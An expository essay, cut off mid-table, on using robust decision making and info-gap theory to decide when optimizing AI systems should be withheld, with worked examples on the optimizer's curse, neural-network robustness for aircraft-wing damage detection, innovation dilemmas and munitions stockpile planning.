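# Using methods for deep uncertainty to decide where optimizing AI should not be deployed

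## Deep uncertainty, optimization and the decision to withhold an AI system

Robust decision making and info-gap theory are methods for choosing a course of action when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a problem works or how likely its outcomes are. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed robust decision making. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, developed info-gap theory. Planners have applied such methods to water supply, flood protection and defence. The methods might also help organisations decide whether to let an AI system that pursues a goal work on a given task at all. Organisations usually have to decide this before they have seen the system fail, so a method that could identify unsuitable tasks in advance would be very useful.

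### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

A roulette player faces risk. She cannot tell where the ball will land, but she knows the odds of every bet on the table.

Ambiguity is uncertainty about the odds themselves. A job seeker in the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) does not know what the next offer will pay, but she knows how wage offers are distributed, so she faces risk. If she moves to a country where she has no idea what employers pay, she faces ambiguity. Economists also call ambiguity Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in 1921.

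Deep uncertainty is wider. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, gave it a definition in three parts, which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* keeps almost unchanged. It exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of the following:

1. the model of the problem, meaning how the main forces in it act on one another;
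2. the probabilities of the key variables;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

When a family is deciding whether an elderly father should move into a care home, his children may disagree about what is causing his falls, how fast he will decline, and whether his safety matters more than his independence. Better medical statistics would help them estimate his rate of decline, but would not settle whether safety or independence should come first.

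The standard theory of rational choice has little to offer this family. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes the theory as starting from a finished table of the available actions, the possible states of the world, and the consequence of each action in each state. The decision maker assigns a probability to each state and a value to each consequence, then maximizes expected utility by choosing the action with the highest probability-weighted average value. A roulette player can easily fill in such a table, but the family cannot agree on which states to include.

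### What an optimizing system can get wrong

An optimizing AI searches for the action or plan that scores highest on a stated objective, according to its model of the task. This includes a program that compares treatments and picks the one with the best predicted result, but not a program that estimates a patient's chance of a stroke. It also includes an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward.

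Four parts of such a system can be wrong, and software that assigns refugees to cities has all four. Its objective may be employment, which leaves out schooling and nearness to relatives. Its model of the world links a person's age, education and language to the chance of a job in each city, and that link may be wrong. Its probabilities may be out of date if a large employer has closed. These three correspond to RAND's three parts, and machine learning adds a fourth, the range of conditions in the training data. If past officials sent few older farmers to a particular city, the system has little data for predicting what would happen if it sent many.

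The fourth fault is awkward because the optimizer can cause it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that a model's bias can be small on historical decisions but large on those made under a new policy. A system that changes who goes where also changes the population for which its predictions need to be accurate.

### The optimizer's curse

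A system whose estimates are right on average will still overestimate the value of the plans it chooses if it always picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose two plans are each worth 100, and the system's estimate for each is equally likely to be 90 or 110, independently of the other. At least one estimate is 110 in three of the four equally likely pairs. The chosen plan's estimate is therefore 110 three times in four and 90 once in four, which averages 105 for a plan worth 100.

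With a third plan of the same kind, the average winning score rises to 107.5. With ten plans it is almost 110, because the chance that all ten estimates come out low is less than one in a thousand. The larger search increases the average error in the winning score without finding a better plan.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces its figures for options of equal true value whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The option with the highest estimate is overestimated on average by 0.56 standard deviations of the estimates when there are two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. The overestimate keeps growing as options are added, though more slowly. The same calculation gives about 3.2 for a thousand options, which is a small search for a computer.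 *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) finds that the same law applies to best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes several answers to a question and a scoring model keeps the one it rates highest.

The general proof compares the winner, which is the option with the highest estimate, with the option that is truly best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. The disappointment, meaning the winner's estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate. That error averages zero, so the average disappointment cannot be negative.

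The overestimate shrinks when the options differ a lot in true value, because the best one then usually scores highest, but it shrinks more slowly than people first thought. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the 2006 paper reported an average disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54. At a spacing of three standard deviations, it is 0.07. Positively correlated errors also weaken the curse, since an error that raises every score equally doesn't change which option ranks first.

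A system can overestimate the value of the plan it picks and still choose well. In the example above, both plans were worth 100, so either choice had zero regret, where regret is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan available for that future. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized experiments, makes the general point that someone who only wants to minimize regret cares about true outcomes and can ignore the estimates once the choice is right. The curse is therefore not enough by itself to rule out optimizing AI, because taking the highest-scoring option may still be the best available policy.

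Problems arise when someone uses the score to decide whether the system is worth having. Bastani and colleagues built a simulated refugee-matching problem in which, by construction, no assignment policy could beat sending people to cities at random. They then ran a published matching algorithm on it and, as is usual, used a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under the new placements. The estimated employment gain was around 60%, but the true gain was zero. Published estimates of the gain from real refugee matching range from 22% to 75%.

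This way of evaluating is normal practice, used in all but two of the 55 papers on data-driven decisions that Bastani and colleagues collected from the journal *Management Science*. Researchers usually defend it by arguing that the model is accurate and stable, that the historical data came from random assignment, that the family of models is rich enough to contain the truth, or that they used separate halves of the data to choose the policy and to judge it. Bastani and colleagues show that large false gains can appear even when all of these conditions hold. Splitting the data deals with chance errors, but it does not remove bias that comes from the way the models are built.

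Where past assignments were random, evaluators can assess the policy without the predictive model by giving weight only to past cases in which the random assignment matched the one the new policy would have made. After Bastani and colleagues privately shared their critique, the developers of one refugee-matching system produced estimates of this kind, which established gains. That system may well have been good all along, but the original evidence could not have shown it.

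Smith and Winkler proposed combining each estimate with a prior view of what such options are usually worth, then choosing on the revised figures. If the prior is sound, the optimizer's curse disappears. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions for this correction are supposed to come from. They are available under risk but missing under deep uncertainty, which is the best reason to treat the optimizer's curse and deep uncertainty as one problem.

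### Choices inside the task and the choice to deploy

An AI system makes choices within a task, such as which city, treatment or route to pick. People separately decide whether to deploy the system, limit it or withhold it. A deployment gate is a rule that a system must satisfy before anyone may release it or use it for a given task. Methods for deep uncertainty can be used for either kind of decision, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

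*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds caution into the agent's decision rule. In one experiment, an agent chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown and possibly hostile process resets both probabilities every round. The agent follows maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It therefore plays the second machine, whose worst case is 0.4, and stays with it even after a long run of wins on the first. This is sensible if the ranges are right, but a person specified them. If the second machine's probability can in fact drop to 0.1, the agent's caution will not reveal the error.

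Other work builds caution into how people use an AI system's advice. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats how much authority an organisation gives an AI's recommendations as a separate decision, which managers revise as they get evidence about the system's reliability. Its formal model needs probabilities for the hidden conditions in which the system operates, so it suits risk better than deep uncertainty. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026) comes closer to deep uncertainty, because it deals with cases where people contest the objectives, feedback comes late and mistakes are hard to undo. It proposes that an AI assistant should block any consequential action until people have committed to the premises behind it.

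Whether to deploy an AI system is a separate question from how cautious the system should be. A plain maximizer may be acceptable for routing parcels through a warehouse, where the owner agrees with the objective and sees the results the same day, while even a very cautious agent may be unacceptable for a task whose purpose is in dispute. Helgeson distinguishes structuring a decision, which means settling which actions, states and outcomes to consider, from choosing among the actions. Much of what makes a task unsuitable for an optimizing AI arises during structuring, before the system computes anything.

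In *Managing innovation dilemmas*, Ben-Haim describes a choice people face with innovations of every kind, from drugs to teaching methods, and his description fits AI closely. The new option is expected to be better than the familiar one, but people know less about how it can go wrong because it is new. They have to decide whether to use it before they come to understand it better.

### Two methods and a question

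Robust decision making (RDM) begins with a proposed plan. Analysts test it against hundreds or thousands of futures, each a complete set of assumptions about the uncertain factors. They look for what the futures in which the plan fails have in common, then revise the plan and test it again. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) says the aim is to improve decisions rather than predictions. The parties do not have to agree on which future is likely before the work starts, which makes RDM attractive when they have been arguing about forecasts for years.

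Info-gap theory begins with a best estimate and a requirement. It ranks options by how wrong the estimate can be before they miss the requirement, and prefers the one that tolerates the largest error. Ben-Haim calls this robust satisficing, which means securing an acceptable result over the widest range of conditions instead of aiming for the best expected one. It can therefore recommend an option with a lower expected score. Ben-Haim (2010) explains that it also differs from maximin, which requires some idea of how bad things can get, whereas info-gap theory requires only a statement of what the decision maker cannot do without. He adds that people who understand a system well can instead use probabilities, or even a model with no uncertainty in it.

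A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that either method is much use for AI. It is well known that uncertainty is dangerous, but a deployment gate has to distinguish the tasks on which an optimizing system will probably fail from those on which it will do fine.

RDM has made this kind of distinction outside AI. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a water agency in Southern California whose long-range plan had ignored climate change. The plan ran at least 20% over its expected cost in about 120 of 200 futures. Three of six uncertain factors explained these failures, but only when they occurred together: rainfall down by 10% or more, a drop of at least 3% in the share of rain reaching the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate on imported water than planners expected. Without that combination, the plan should do reasonably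 well. A version that kept the same early investments, but was reviewed every five years and adjusted when the gap between supply and demand grew too wide, failed in about 30 futures.

The method also does not always lead to caution. Lempert and colleagues describe a study of whether federal terrorism insurance would cost American taxpayers money. Two US government agencies had concluded that it would, assuming that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. The RDM analysis varied 17 factors and found that the insurance saved money over a very wide range of assumptions, including almost any nonzero level of compensation.

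This approach is harder to apply to AI. The water agency had a computer model of its region that analysts could run as often as they liked. Many tasks that people now consider giving to AI have no such model, and whoever builds one has to decide which factors to include. A map of where one AI system fails could also mislead analysts about its successor. Helgeson points out that a division of futures into good and bad fits the policy from which the analysis began and may suit other policies less well.

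In each case, from neural networks to nuclear crises, a useful method must identify conditions of failure that people could have checked before deployment. It must also allow deployment on tasks where an optimizing system does well, because a method that classifies every task as deeply uncertain adds nothing to the general point that uncertainty is dangerous.

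## Neural networks with uncertain inputs: how info-gap theory works

Info-gap theory grew out of the study of mechanical reliability, according to the Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, and a beam is still the easiest example to start with. An engineer choosing a beam for a storeroom floor has an estimate of the load, but the owner may one day fill the room with paper, and nobody knows the heaviest load the floor will ever carry. The engineer therefore can't design for the worst case, but she can work out how far the load could exceed her estimate before the beam breaks.

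Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, does the calculation for a beam that rests on a support at each end. The estimated load is φ̃ newtons on every metre, and the real load may differ from it by up to h at any point. The greatest bending moment comes in the middle of the beam and equals (φ̃ + h)L²/8, where L is the length. The beam fails if this exceeds a critical value M_c. Setting the two equal and solving for h gives

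ĥ = 8M_c/L² − φ̃

For example, a four-metre beam might have a critical moment of 2,000 newton-metres and an estimated load of 600 newtons per metre (invented figures). Then ĥ is 400 newtons per metre, so the load can exceed the estimate by two thirds before the beam can fail.

### The parts of an info-gap analysis

The general theory keeps the same parts. The analyst starts with a best estimate, ũ, of whatever is uncertain, which may be a single number, a list of numbers or the shape of a curve. Around it she places a family of sets of possible errors, of which the simplest is

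U(h) = { u : |u − ũ| ≤ h }, for every h ≥ 0

Here h is the horizon of uncertainty. At h = 0 the set contains only the estimate. As h grows, each set contains all the smaller ones, and h has no upper limit. The analyst therefore does not know which value in a given set is the true one, or how large a set she needs to be sure of including it.

She also needs a model of the result R(q, u) that option q would produce if the truth were u, and a requirement, r_c, which is the worst result the decision maker can accept. The info-gap robustness of the option is

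ĥ(q, r_c) = max { h : the smallest R(q, u) for u in U(h) is at least r_c }

To compute the robustness, she finds the worst result at a small horizon, then widens the horizon until the worst result falls to r_c. The robustness is the horizon at that point. For costs or stresses, where less is better, she widens the horizon until the largest result rises to r_c. An option that misses the requirement even if the estimate is exactly right has a robustness of zero.

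Robustness falls or stays level as the requirement rises. Widening the horizon adds possibilities and removes none, so the worst result can only stay the same or get worse. It therefore falls to a high requirement no later than to a low one. Ben-Haim calls this the pessimist's theorem in his notes.

If the decision maker sets the requirement equal to the predicted result, the robustness is normally zero, because even the smallest harmful error makes the result fall short. Ben-Haim calls this zeroing. For example, if a vendor advertises a predicted score of 100, a requirement of 100 leaves no room for error. Zeroing is separate from the optimizer's curse, since it applies even when there is only one option.

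Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, compares two ways of choosing. An optimizer picks the option with the largest predicted result, R(q, ũ), while a robust satisficer picks the option with the largest robustness, ĥ(q, r_c). A computer could do either, since both maximize something, but the second calculation requires someone to state the requirement, r_c, first.

### Two systems whose robustness curves cross

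Suppose a hospital is choosing software to schedule its operating theatres. System A packs the day tightly and should get through 100 operations a week. System B leaves gaps and should get through 80. Both rely on forecasts of how long operations take. For each minute that the average operation runs over its forecast, A completes four fewer operations a week and B completes one fewer.

If the overrun may be as large as h minutes, the worst results are 100 − 4h for A and 80 − h for B. Setting each equal to the requirement gives the robustness:

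ĥ_A = (100 − r_c)/4

ĥ_B = 80 − r_c

| Operations required per week | Robustness of A (minutes) | Robustness of B (minutes) | Preferred system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 20 | B |
| 70 | 7.5 | 10 | B |
| 73.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 | Either |
| 78 | 5.5 | 2 | A |
| 90 | 2.5 | 0 | A |

On a graph of robustness against the requirement, the lines for A and B cross at about 73.3 operations. An optimizer who trusted the forecasts would buy A in every row. The robust satisficer buys B if the hospital needs 70 operations and A if it needs 78. The more demanding requirement favors A, although A is the more fragile system, so robustness is not the same as caution. B's forecast is too close to 78 to leave much room for error.

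The example also shows how info-gap theory differs from maximin. Suppose the hospital knows that the overrun will never exceed eight minutes. At eight minutes A manages 68 operations and B manages 72, so maximin selects B. But if the hospital needs 78, B's guaranteed 72 is not enough, and it does better with A, which meets the need up to an overrun of 5.5 minutes. Ben-Haim (2016), in *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps*, makes the same comparison with a pair of crossing curves and concludes that the two rules can disagree even when the analysts using them accept the same limit on the error.

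Info-gap theory uses no probabilities, but the more robust system is sometimes also more likely to succeed. If both systems face the same overrun and the hospital needs 70 operations, B succeeds whenever A does, and in some other cases too, so B's chance of success is at least as high as A's, however likely a long overrun is. The argument fails if A also comes with better forecasts, because its overruns may then be shorter than B's. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, says that greater robustness means a greater chance of success in many important situations, but not always.

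The calculation depends on two judgments that a buyer should examine closely. The first is the rate at which each system loses performance. If A lost two operations per minute instead of four, its robustness at a requirement of 70 would be 15, and the hospital would prefer it to B. Someone has to estimate that rate, usually from the same limited knowledge that made the analysis necessary. The hospital can at least use a common unit, the minute, for both systems. When one option is just less familiar than another, Ben-Haim's lecture notes multiply its errors by a factor greater than one, which the analyst has to choose.

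The other judgment is how much robustness is enough. The table ranks B above A at 70 operations, but a tolerance of ten minutes may still be too little, and the theory assumes that nobody knows how large the error could be. Ben-Haim leaves this judgment to the analyst, who can have confidence in a decision if its robustness is large. That is tolerable when someone has to pick one of two systems, but more awkward for a deployment gate, where "neither" is a possible answer and the rule needs a threshold. Sniedovich (2010) also argues in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* that the measure detects only robustness to small errors around the estimate, an objection Ben-Haim rejects.

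### Favourable errors

Operations can also finish early. The opportuneness function covers errors that help. It takes a windfall target, r_w, which is a result better than the prediction, and finds how wrong the estimate must be before that result becomes possible:

β̂(q, r_w) = min { h : the largest R(q, u) for u in U(h) is at least r_w }

A small value is good here because a small surprise is then enough. If each minute saved gives A four more operations and B one more, A can reach 110 operations by saving 2.5 minutes, while B would need to save 30 minutes.

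The pattern is common when one option is new. *Innovations and Info-Gaps*, a chapter in *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, compares an innovative and a standard design for a small electrostatic device. Their robustness curves cross at a requirement of 2.4, and the innovative design is more opportune at every target above its own predicted result. The chapter suggests using opportuneness to choose between the two designs when they are about equally robust.

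In decisions about AI, robustness seems to deserve more weight than opportuneness. Robustness guarantees an acceptable result for every error up to its horizon, while opportuneness shows only that a windfall is possible. Ben-Haim notes that analysts in health and technological safety concentrate on robustness, while some in finance look mainly for opportunities.

### One hundred networks and an aircraft wing

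Pierce, Ben-Haim, Worden and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of Neural Network Robust Reliability Using Information-Gap Theory*, applied info-gap theory to neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers. They tried it on three tasks, each with its own network: sorting two-dimensional points from a known Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, sorting cases from a breast cancer database into two classes, and looking for damage in an aircraft wing.

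*Robust Reliability of Neural Networks Using Information-Gap Models* (Worden, Pierce and Manson, 2006) describes the wing, which came from a Gnat, a small jet, and had nine removable panels. The engineers vibrated the wing, recorded its motion with 12 sensors, and took off panels to simulate damage. From these recordings they picked nine features, each sensitive to the loss of a particular panel, and scored how unusual each feature was compared with the intact wing. The network took the nine scores as inputs and predicted which panel was missing.

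At first they trained and chose networks in the ordinary way. They tried one to 15 units in the network's middle layer, found that four worked best, and compared 100 separately trained networks of that size. The best one correctly classified 97.3% of the validation data, which engineers use to choose between networks, but 92.9% of fresh test data. The optimizer's curse predicts a drop like this for the best of 100 candidates.

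The engineers then turned to info-gap analysis because they worried that sensor noise in service might be quite different from the noise in the training data. They could use probabilistic methods to estimate how likely a mistake was, but they wanted a definite bound for cases in which a user cannot accept a particular mistake at all. They replaced each input x with the interval from x − β to x + β, where β serves as the horizon h, and then calculated, layer by layer, the range of outputs these inputs could produce.

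With β at zero the network names one panel. As β grows, the output ranges widen and overlap until several panels are possible answers. The engineers defined the worst-case rate as the share of test cases in which the correct panel is the only possible answer. The best-case rate also counts the cases in which the correct panel is one of several. The worst-case rates of the 100 networks spread out quickly:

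| Input error, β | Lowest worst-case rate | Highest worst-case rate | Network with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.7% | 93.6% | No. 71 |
| 0.002 | 82.5% | 92.3% | No. 10 |
| 0.01 | 67.7% | 84.8% | No. 74 |
| 0.02 | 38.7% | 74.6% | No. 74 |
| 0.05 | 3.5% | 40.1% | No. 93 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 9.8% | No. 21 |

Network 71 performed best on clean data but not at any other error size the engineers tried. Pierce and colleagues conclude from their three tasks that the network that performs best on data with little uncertainty is usually not the best when the inputs are more uncertain.

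The changes of leader are weaker evidence than some of the other results. With 594 test cases, each case changes a rate by about 0.17 percentage points, so some of the reshuffling among the top few networks could be luck. The engineers also picked the most robust networks with the same test data that they used to report the rates, which reintroduces the optimizer's curse. Network 74 would probably do a little worse on new data than it does in the table.

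The widening gap is much harder to explain by chance. The best and worst networks are less than six percentage points apart on clean data, which is what ordinary testing uses, but 36 points apart at an error of 0.02. If the airline requires a worst-case rate of 80%, network 74 still meets it at an error of 0.014, while network 48 already misses it at 0.004.

This is about as good as evidence for a deployment decision gets. Large input errors cause the failure, and an airline can measure the noise in its sensors before it uses any network on a wing. If the error might reach 0.05, the table supports withholding all 100 networks, since even the best is guaranteed to be right in only 40% of cases. If the error stays below 0.002, several networks would probably be good enough.

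In the wing example, people did the optimizing when they selected the network with the highest score. The network itself only identifies a missing panel, so it is not an optimizing AI. The selection rule worked well on clean data but poorly on noisy data, although the task and its objective were the same.

### Certifying networks against input errors

Networks with nine inputs are now outdated, but researchers have since developed the idea much further. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reviews methods for proving that a network's decision will stay the same despite changes to its input. In one of its examples, turning a single pixel green in a dashboard camera image makes a network read a red traffic light as green.

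A central quantity in this work is the maximal safe radius, the largest distance from a given input within which every altered input leads to the same decision. This is the same as info-gap robustness, with the recorded input as the best estimate and an unchanged decision as the requirement. A network that misclassifies a picture can also have a large safe radius, and it will then misclassify every picture within that radius.

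Computing the radius exactly is intractable for networks of realistic size, so researchers calculate bounds on it. A crude method is to pass intervals through the network, but this can exaggerate the danger. In a small example network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang, one unit takes the sum of two inputs and another takes their difference, with negative values set to zero. A later unit adds the first to three times the second. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, each of the first two units can reach 2, so interval arithmetic gives the later unit a maximum of 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. But the first two units can't both reach 2 together, because the sum is 2 only when the second input is 1, and the difference is 2 only when that input is −1. The true maximum is 6. Some of the failures in the wing table may likewise have occurred because the bound was too loose to rule out a mistake that no real input would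 cause.

Newer methods keep track of some of these connections by carrying straight-line bounds, rather than plain intervals, through the layers. They are still incomplete, meaning they sometimes cannot determine whether a network is safe. Complete methods always can, but they need more computing. Robohub, a robotics news site, describes one technique that, for any input, either finds a similar-looking version that the network gets wrong or guarantees that none exists. Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend certification for safety- and security-critical uses, because it takes too many resources to apply everywhere.

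They also describe methods that work backwards from an output to the set of inputs that provably lead to it. This could be more useful for deciding whether to deploy a system than a radius around one picture, because the set describes conditions that people can compare with those where they plan to use the system.

A certificate covers only the kind of change that its author specified. Robohub describes a 2018 experiment in which a black-and-white sticker on a stop sign could make a driverless car's network misread the sign. A guarantee against small changes to every pixel does not cover the sticker, which changes a few pixels a great deal, no matter how much computing power went into the proof. Info-gap theory in general has the same limitation, because widening the horizon makes the listed errors larger but does not add kinds of error that the analyst left out.

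### The innovation dilemma

An organisation considering AI usually already has clerks, doctors or drivers doing the work, and it has to decide whether to replace what they do. Ben-Haim calls this choice between the promising and the familiar an innovation dilemma. It arises when somebody has a critical need that current practice may or may not meet. *What Strategic Planners Need to Know in the Age of Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2022) gives computer control of a car's steering and braking as one example, with the human driver as the familiar option, and extends the idea to choices between war and peace.

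He answers that people should change current practice if it is plainly failing and have no need to if it is doing fine. Between these cases, the choice depends on what they require.

In one of his examples, farmers in a poor region need 1,171 kilograms of wheat per hectare to survive. Their traditional methods produce that much in 95% of years, a figure known from long experience, so disaster comes about once in 20 years. New seeds, better irrigation and machinery would raise the estimate to 99.67%, or one disaster in 303 years. But that estimate depends on how often very bad harvests occur with the new methods, and hardly anyone has seen one, so the true figure could be lower than 95%.

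If the farmers can accept a survival rate of 95%, the traditional methods have unlimited robustness, because nobody doubts that they achieve it. If the farmers need 96%, the traditional methods have no robustness, and only the innovation might reach that rate. The farmers can work this out without assigning a probability to the innovation's errors, because they know whether the traditional methods will meet their requirement.

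AI systems often have the same weakness as the new seeds. A company can measure average accuracy on thousands of test cases in an afternoon, but it needs far longer to learn the rate of rare, disastrous errors, which is often what a hospital or an airline cares about most.

In most real choices the familiar option is uncertain too. Ben-Haim's engineering example is a hole drilled in a metal plate, where the stress at the edge is a multiple of the stress elsewhere. An unpolished hole should be perfectly round, with a multiple of 2.0, but it may have fine blemishes that raise the stress. Polishing removes them but leaves the hole slightly out of round, with a predicted multiple of 2.9. The robustness curves cross at 3.3, so the unpolished hole is more robust if the multiple has to stay below 3.3, and the polished hole is more robust if the plate can bear more.

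Info-gap theory implies that a better predicted score is a poor reason to replace an established procedure with AI if the procedure reliably meets the need, but that uncertainty about the AI is also a poor reason to keep a procedure that cannot meet it. For example, if a regulator requires only that cars be as safe as they are today, human drivers are hard to beat on robustness, because they meet that standard by definition as long as conditions stay the same. If the regulator requires road deaths to be halved, human drivers have no robustness for that requirement, while the computer may have some.

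A good objection to robust satisficing is that it gives no credit for results above the requirement. The hospital that needed 70 operations gave up 20 predicted operations a week to gain 2.5 minutes of tolerance, which may be a bad trade for patients on the waiting list. Choosing a requirement, such as treating today's road deaths as acceptable, is also a value judgment that the calculation takes as given. The slope of the robustness curve at least shows how much must be given up for more tolerance. For each extra minute, a hospital that uses A has to lower its requirement by four operations, while a hospital that uses B has to lower it by one.

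People who agree on every fact can still draw opposite conclusions from the same curves if they disagree about the requirement. A manager who needs 70 operations, for example, will want a different system from a minister who needs 78. Info-gap theory cannot settle their dispute, but they can use it to see that they disagree about the requirement and that more testing of the software will not resolve this.

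The familiar option is not always well understood either. *Policy Dilemma of Innovation* (Ben-Haim, Osteen and Moffitt, 2013) studies the light brown apple moth, an Australian species that turned up in California in 2007. Officials could try to eradicate it or make the conventional choice, which was to do nothing and leave farmers to cope. Using figures typical of the case, some experts put the loss at $1.1 billion a year and thought nothing would help. Others thought a $90 million programme could hold the annual loss to $550 million, and a third group said the moth was harmless. The experts' estimates of the cost of doing nothing therefore ran from zero to more than a billion dollars a year. The programme itself might bring trade sanctions or harm people's health, which could push the total above $1.1 billion. The government began aerial spraying, residents protested, a court stopped the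 spraying in 2008, and officials later concluded that they could no longer eradicate the moth.

An established procedure has a record only for the conditions in which people have used it, so someone should check that those conditions still hold before treating it as the safe option. Ben-Haim (2024), in *Info-Gap Theory*, says that the resolution of an innovation dilemma is "never unambiguous", which seems fair. The analysis is most helpful when the options' robustness curves are far apart at the required level of performance, because moderate changes in the analyst's judgments then wouldn't change the choice.

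### Errors in the objective and actions over time

The wing study tested one kind of error, uncertainty in the inputs. Everyone agreed that the network should name the missing panel, and its answer in one test case did not affect the next. With optimizing AI, people often disagree about the goal, and one decision often affects later ones.

Info-gap theory can represent errors in an objective's weights. Ben-Haim's lecture notes on robust satisficing give an example, a choice between two lotteries whose probabilities are clear but whose prizes have uncertain value to the player. The robust satisficer always chooses the same lottery as the optimizer, so in this example the method does not catch a faulty objective. An error in the values shifts the estimated advantage of one lottery over the other, and a shift of a given size is equally possible in either direction, so the lottery that starts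 ahead is also the more robust choice. Widening the horizon of uncertainty lowers confidence in the choice but never reverses it.

That result depends on Ben-Haim's set-up, which has two options and errors spread symmetrically around the estimate. An analyst who knows more about how the objective might be wrong could get a different answer, but she has to think of the missing item first, because widening the horizon of uncertainty will not add it. In the refugee-matching case, she can add schooling to the employment objective with an estimated weight of zero and then ask how large the weight could be before the placements become unacceptable.

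Errors can also grow over time, because a system's earlier actions change the situations it meets later. When the hospital's theatres overrun on Monday, patients move to Tuesday, and Tuesday's schedule starts out wrong. Suppose that each step can at worst double the error from the step before. After ten steps the error can be up to 1,024 times as large, so a system that can tolerate an error of 8 at the end can tolerate less than 0.01 at the start. A test of single decisions, like the one on the wing, would miss this growth.

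The theory extends to sequences of decisions. Ben-Haim and colleagues define robustness for any number of periods and work through a two-period version of the moth problem. The analyst then needs a model of how each period's result affects the next, which is fairly easy to build for a queue of patients but much harder when the system acts on people who notice what it is doing. In his 2022 lecture, Ben-Haim gives the example of police who concentrate on a group that they think commits more crime. Arrests rise in that group while crime rises in others, and the police do not know in advance how strongly either will respond. He argues that some of this uncertainty cannot be modeled, because people act on what they know and nobody can predict what they will discover.

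## Munitions planning: how robust decision making works

An air force has to buy its bombs and missiles years before it knows which war it will need them for. Loeb (2005), in a dissertation on precision-guided munitions, wrote that planners predicted demand from a few specific war scenarios and did not make cost an integral part of the analysis, so they could not easily see how much worse a cheaper stockpile would perform across the many wars that might happen. With robust decision making (RDM), analysts test each stockpile against a large number of different wars. They don't need a best estimate, as they would with info-gap theory.

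### One best stockpile or 196 good ones

Brooks, Bankes and Bennett (1997), in *Weapon Mix and Exploratory Analysis*, first approached the problem with an optimizing model of an air campaign, using best estimates for everything. The model calculated that the campaign would end soonest, in 22 days, with a stockpile of 15,502 weapons of one class, 6,960 of another and 5,003 of a third.

Then they lowered the reliability of the first class of weapon, and the recommended number of those weapons fell, rose slightly and fell again. It was 15,502 at full reliability, 12,781 at 90%, 12,927 at 85% and 12,446 at 80%. An analyst who saw this might suspect a bug, demand more precise data, or buy enough weapons to cover every recommendation.

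Tailoring the stockpile to each reliability figure was unnecessary. When the researchers put the stockpile for 80% reliability into the 90% case, the campaign still took about 22 days, and the other swaps made no difference either. The model had been selecting among stockpiles whose campaign lengths differed by a fraction of a day. Brooks and colleagues then searched for alternatives and found 196 stockpiles that allowed the campaign to finish in 22 or 23 days with fully reliable weapons. Some of these also worked at 90% and 85%, so a commander could choose one of them without worrying about the exact reliability figure.

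An optimizing AI that reports a single plan can hide the same thing, because that plan may beat a more robust one by a margin too small to matter. But the 196 stockpiles were good only within the model, which assumed good weather and no aircraft losses. The researchers never varied the weather, so the search could not show which stockpiles would do badly under cloud.

### Framing the decision and running the futures

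*Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) divides robust decision making into four steps: framing the decision, generating cases, finding vulnerabilities and comparing trade-offs. Analysts then usually revise the plan and repeat the steps.

To frame the decision, the parties list what they cannot control, what they could do, and how they will measure success. They also need a model, usually a computer simulation, that connects the three. RAND calls this framework XLRM, for exogenous uncertainties, levers, relationships and measures. A colonel who fears that an enemy will jam satellite signals can have jamming added to the uncertainties, even if everyone else thinks it far-fetched. People who disagree about goals can each add a measure.

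The computer then runs every plan in every future, so ten plans and 1,000 futures need 10,000 runs. Brooks and colleagues needed 1,150 runs of between 35 minutes and two and a half hours each, which kept up to 13 workstations busy for four or five days.

Thirty factors with only two possible values each give more than a billion futures. Even a fast model cannot cover them all, so analysts have to choose a sample. In a climate policy study, Robalino and Lempert first used data and economic theory to narrow the range of each factor, then used a search program to select 1,611 futures to represent the rest. The sample is meant to cover the plausible futures, regardless of how likely each one is.

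### Regret and fixed standards

Before anyone can look for failures, the parties have to decide what counts as one. RDM studies often use regret. If V(s, f) is the value that plan s achieves in future f, then

regret(s, f) = max V(s′, f) − V(s, f)

where the maximum is over all the plans s′ under comparison. Some analysts divide this by the maximum, which gives regret as a share of the best achievable result. A plan then fails in any future where its regret is too large.

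The alternative is to use a fixed standard, the satisficing threshold v. A plan succeeds if V(s, f) is at least v, regardless of how the other plans do. The table below compares three invented stockpiles by the percentage of targets they would destroy in 30 days, with regret in brackets.

| Stockpile | Short war | Short war with jamming | Long war | Two wars at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly satellite-guided | 95 (0) | 40 (35) | 80 (0) | 45 (5) |
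| Mixed | 85 (10) | 70 (5) | 75 (5) | 50 (0) |
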